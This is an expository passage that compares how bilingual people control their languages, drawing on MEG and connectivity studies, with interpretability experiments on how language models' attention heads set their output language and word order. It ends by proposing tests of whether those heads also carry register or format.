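Laboratory tasks may demand general-purpose control that ordinary bilingual conversation doesn't. Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen (2017), in *Bilingual Language Switching in the Laboratory versus in the Wild*, tested this using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the magnetic fields from brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Nineteen Arabic-English bilinguals named pictures under three conditions.

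| What participants saw before the picture | Choice of language | Average naming time | Extra prefrontal and cingulate activity on switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coloured square | Set by the colour | 1,159 ms | Yes, at about 100–295 ms |
| One of two people, each speaking one language | Set by the person | 1,140 ms | Yes, at 100–160 ms |
| A bilingual person | Free | 1,094 ms | No |

Participants switched on about 48% of free-choice trials, so too few switches can't explain the lack of extra activity. Only the coloured squares produced a reliable switch cost. The adaptive control hypothesis predicts this pattern.

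Participants also listened to clips from a real conversation that contained 70 language switches. These switches increased activity in auditory regions but not in the prefrontal or cingulate cortex. When participants heard single words in the laboratory tasks, switches did engage those control regions, even when the supposed speaker was bilingual.

This is good evidence that changing language doesn't in itself require strong general control, but weaker evidence that free switching requires none. Responses still tended to be slower on free switches, although the difference wasn't reliable. MEG also didn't cover the caudate and other deep regions, which might be involved. The natural conversation tested listening, where someone else had already chosen the language.

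Another result from the experiment fits La Heij's proposal that a speaker's message includes a language cue. A classifier could distinguish the three conditions using the MEG signal, from soon after the cue until 480 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Speakers thus seemed to keep information about the listener or cue available while finding the word, though the result doesn't show how they used it.

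### Why shared activity does not prove inhibition

Even if language control and general control use the same brain regions, those regions might not be suppressing anything. General control includes keeping a goal in mind, noticing conflict and directing attention, and a speaker could need all three to strengthen English words. *Consequences of multilingualism for neural architecture* treats it as unsettled whether bilinguals inhibit the non-target language, strengthen the target language or select it in some other way.

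The anterior cingulate might simply respond to effort. Teubner-Rhodes (2020), in *Cognitive Persistence and Executive Function in the Multilingual Brain During Aging*, argues that it reflects people's willingness to keep trying when a task is hard. In one experiment she cites, rats with damage to this region were more likely to give up when they had to climb a barrier for a reward, even though the task involved no competing response to suppress.

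Finding a word one rarely uses also takes effort. An unbalanced bilingual might therefore have more cingulate activity than a balanced one when speaking the weaker language, even without inhibiting the stronger language more strongly. The caudate results from Ma and colleagues suggest a similar ambiguity, since using only English produced about as much caudate activity as mixing the languages.

To distinguish boosting from inhibition, researchers need to know which language a control region acts on. This is hard to tell with two spoken languages because they use largely the same parts of the brain. Li and colleagues therefore studied people who spoke Mandarin and used Chinese Sign Language. They chose one region more active in speaking and another more active in signing, and measured how closely activity in each followed activity in the control regions.

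Fourteen hearing teachers from schools for deaf children named pictures in one language at a time. The table gives the average strength of each connection between two brain regions, as a correlation converted to a scale suitable for averaging. A higher number means that activity in the two regions rose and fell together more closely.

| Connection | While signing | While speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate to sign region | 0.76 | 0.46 |
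| Anterior cingulate to speech region | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Caudate to sign region | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Caudate to speech region | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The cingulate was more closely connected to the speech region during speaking and to the sign region during signing. Li and colleagues conclude that it probably strengthens the target language. If it mainly detected or suppressed interference from Mandarin, they would have expected its connection to the speech region to be at least as strong during signing as during speaking.

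The caudate was more strongly connected to the speech region when people were signing, as one would expect if it were suppressing speech. Li and colleagues suggest that it might help prevent interference from Mandarin, the stronger language. One control region may therefore boost the target language while another suppresses the competing one.

In a second experiment, participants alternated between the two languages. The cingulate's connection to the speech region weakened to 0.28, compared with an average of 0.45 when people used one language at a time, while its connection to the sign region stayed about the same. Alternating also slowed Mandarin by 223 milliseconds but didn't slow signing. Mandarin could have slowed because participants inhibited it or because the cingulate supported it less, and Li and colleagues accept both possibilities.

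Each experiment had only 14 participants, and a correlation between two regions doesn't show that one influences the other, let alone whether the influence is positive or negative.

### Word order and output language in models

The equivalent question for a language model is whether the components that set its output language also carry other instructions, such as to write formally, produce a list or summarise a text. If they do, those components are general-purpose rather than specific to language.

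Lasnier and colleagues partly answered this question by finding that their language heads were mostly different from the translation heads responsible for preserving meaning. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) draws a finer distinction, between a language's words and its word order. It studies Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, a smaller model trained on a more balanced mixture of languages.

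Word order normally depends on the language. French puts the noun first in "voiture verte" ("green car"), while Dutch, like English, puts the adjective first. The researchers gave a model an English sentence about a green car and the beginning of its French translation. They then copied in vectors from a run in which the model was about to write "red chair" in Dutch. In their Llama 3 example, the most likely next word changed in three steps.

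| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely next word | What came from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | "Voiture" (French for "car") | Nothing |
| 14–16 | "Verte" (French for "green") | Word order |
| 17–18 | "Groene" (Dutch for "green") | Word order and language |
| 19 onwards | "Rode" (Dutch for "red") | Word order, language and concept |

In the middle step, the model was choosing a French word in a position where Dutch word order calls for an adjective. The researchers averaged over many language pairs and tested three kinds of word order in each model. Word order changed at an earlier layer than language in eight of the nine combinations of model and word order, and at the same layer in the ninth. However, the effect on word order alone was small, raising the probability of the relevant word by at most 0.10, and by almost nothing in mGPT.

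The logit lens gave a similar result without any copying. When Llama 3 was translating into French, its middle layers gave the English noun "apple" a higher probability than the English adjective "red", which matches French word order. An English default can therefore affect which words a model favours without imposing English grammar.

To find the components responsible, the researchers copied one attention head at a time in the layer where word order changed. They scored head *h* by

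*R* = *P*(*t* | *h* copied) / average of *P*(*t* | one head copied),

where *t* is a possible next word and the average is over all heads in the layer. If copying one head gives "verte" a probability of 0.06 and the average for all heads is 0.02, *R* is 3. In Llama 3 and Aya, a single head stood out for words that fit the new order. In mGPT the effect was spread over several heads, and the strongest one also affected the language.

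The researchers then replaced the Llama 3 head's output with its average output from translations into another language. When the model was translating into French, using the average from Vietnamese, which also puts nouns before adjectives, changed little. Using the average from German shifted the prediction towards an adjective without making German words more likely. The changes were small, as expected from altering one head, and didn't appear when the original target language was German.

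This head seems to carry "noun first" or "adjective first" rather than "French" or "German". It is general in that it does the same job for many languages, but that job is still part of producing language. The model must also have used information about the target language earlier to choose the word order.

### Testing language heads on other instructions

The word-order experiment makes it more plausible that language heads have a narrow function, because even word order, which is closely tied to language, can be transmitted separately from it. The experiment doesn't test whether those heads carry anything besides language.

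Other experiments have tested only whether the components that control language also affect meaning and general ability. When Gandikota and colleagues copied language heads, this never changed which shape a model named, and the edit by Saha and colleagues hardly affected performance on other tasks. But instructions about register or format are more likely to share components with the choice of language, because they also concern how to say something.

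None of these experiments tested whether a model without its language heads could still write formally, produce a table on request or summarise a text instead of translating it. Register would be a good place to start, because if choosing a language is like choosing a register, as Mubarik suggests, the same heads might control both.

Register is easy to measure in French and German because each has an informal and a formal word for "you" ("tu" and "vous" in French, "du" and "Sie" in German). A researcher could run a model on a prompt that calls for informal French, stop just before the word for "you", and replace the language heads' outputs with those from another run.

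| Run that supplies the outputs | If the heads carry only language | If they also carry register |
|---|---|---|
| Formal French | "Tu" | "Vous" |
| Informal German | "Du" | "Du" |
| Formal German | "Du" | "Sie" |

The researcher should also find the heads that matter most for register and check whether they change the language. Copying random heads would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. Switching heads off would be less informative, because a model without its language heads may write so badly that it fails at every instruction.

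Testing format would need more care, because an instruction to write a table directly changes the scores of digits, brackets and line breaks. The researcher would have to use other language-neutral tokens as the baseline.

### General control without a controller

A transformer has no equivalent of Green's supervisory system, which monitors other processes and intervenes when they conflict. Information passes through the layers in a fixed order, and the components that carry out an instruction are of the same kind as those that store facts. But training could produce components that help carry out many different instructions, because such components would help the model predict many kinds of text.

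An attention head could easily work this way. Its output at one position is

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*Vy*ⱼ,

where *a*ⱼ is how much it attends to position *j*, *y*ⱼ is the vector there and *V* is a matrix belonging to the head. The same matrix applies to whatever the head attends to. If the head attends to instructions, and *V* preserves information about both language and register, it will pass on "French" from one prompt and "formal" from another. The language heads already do something similar on a smaller scale, since the same heads carry different target languages.

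Even if copying a head's output changed both language and register, the head might still encode them separately. Its output is a vector, so language could correspond to one direction and register to another. To find out, a researcher would have to copy the component along each direction separately, which takes little more work than the original experiment. Brain researchers would similarly have to look inside a region where two tasks overlap, but an MRI scan can't distinguish single neurons.

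Suppression could be general-purpose too. Suppose a neuron in a late layer lowers the score of whichever word has the highest score. In a French sentence where the English word "large" scores higher than the French word "grand", this neuron would help the model choose "grand", although it isn't specific to either language. LAPE and similar measures would miss this neuron because they select only neurons whose activity differs between languages.

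Research on bilinguals tends to have the opposite bias, towards finding general control. Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues chose the regions for their main analyses partly because earlier work had linked them to both language control and general control. Researchers could look for general control in models in the same way, by starting with components that affect how a model follows many kinds of instruction and then testing which of them also affect the output language.
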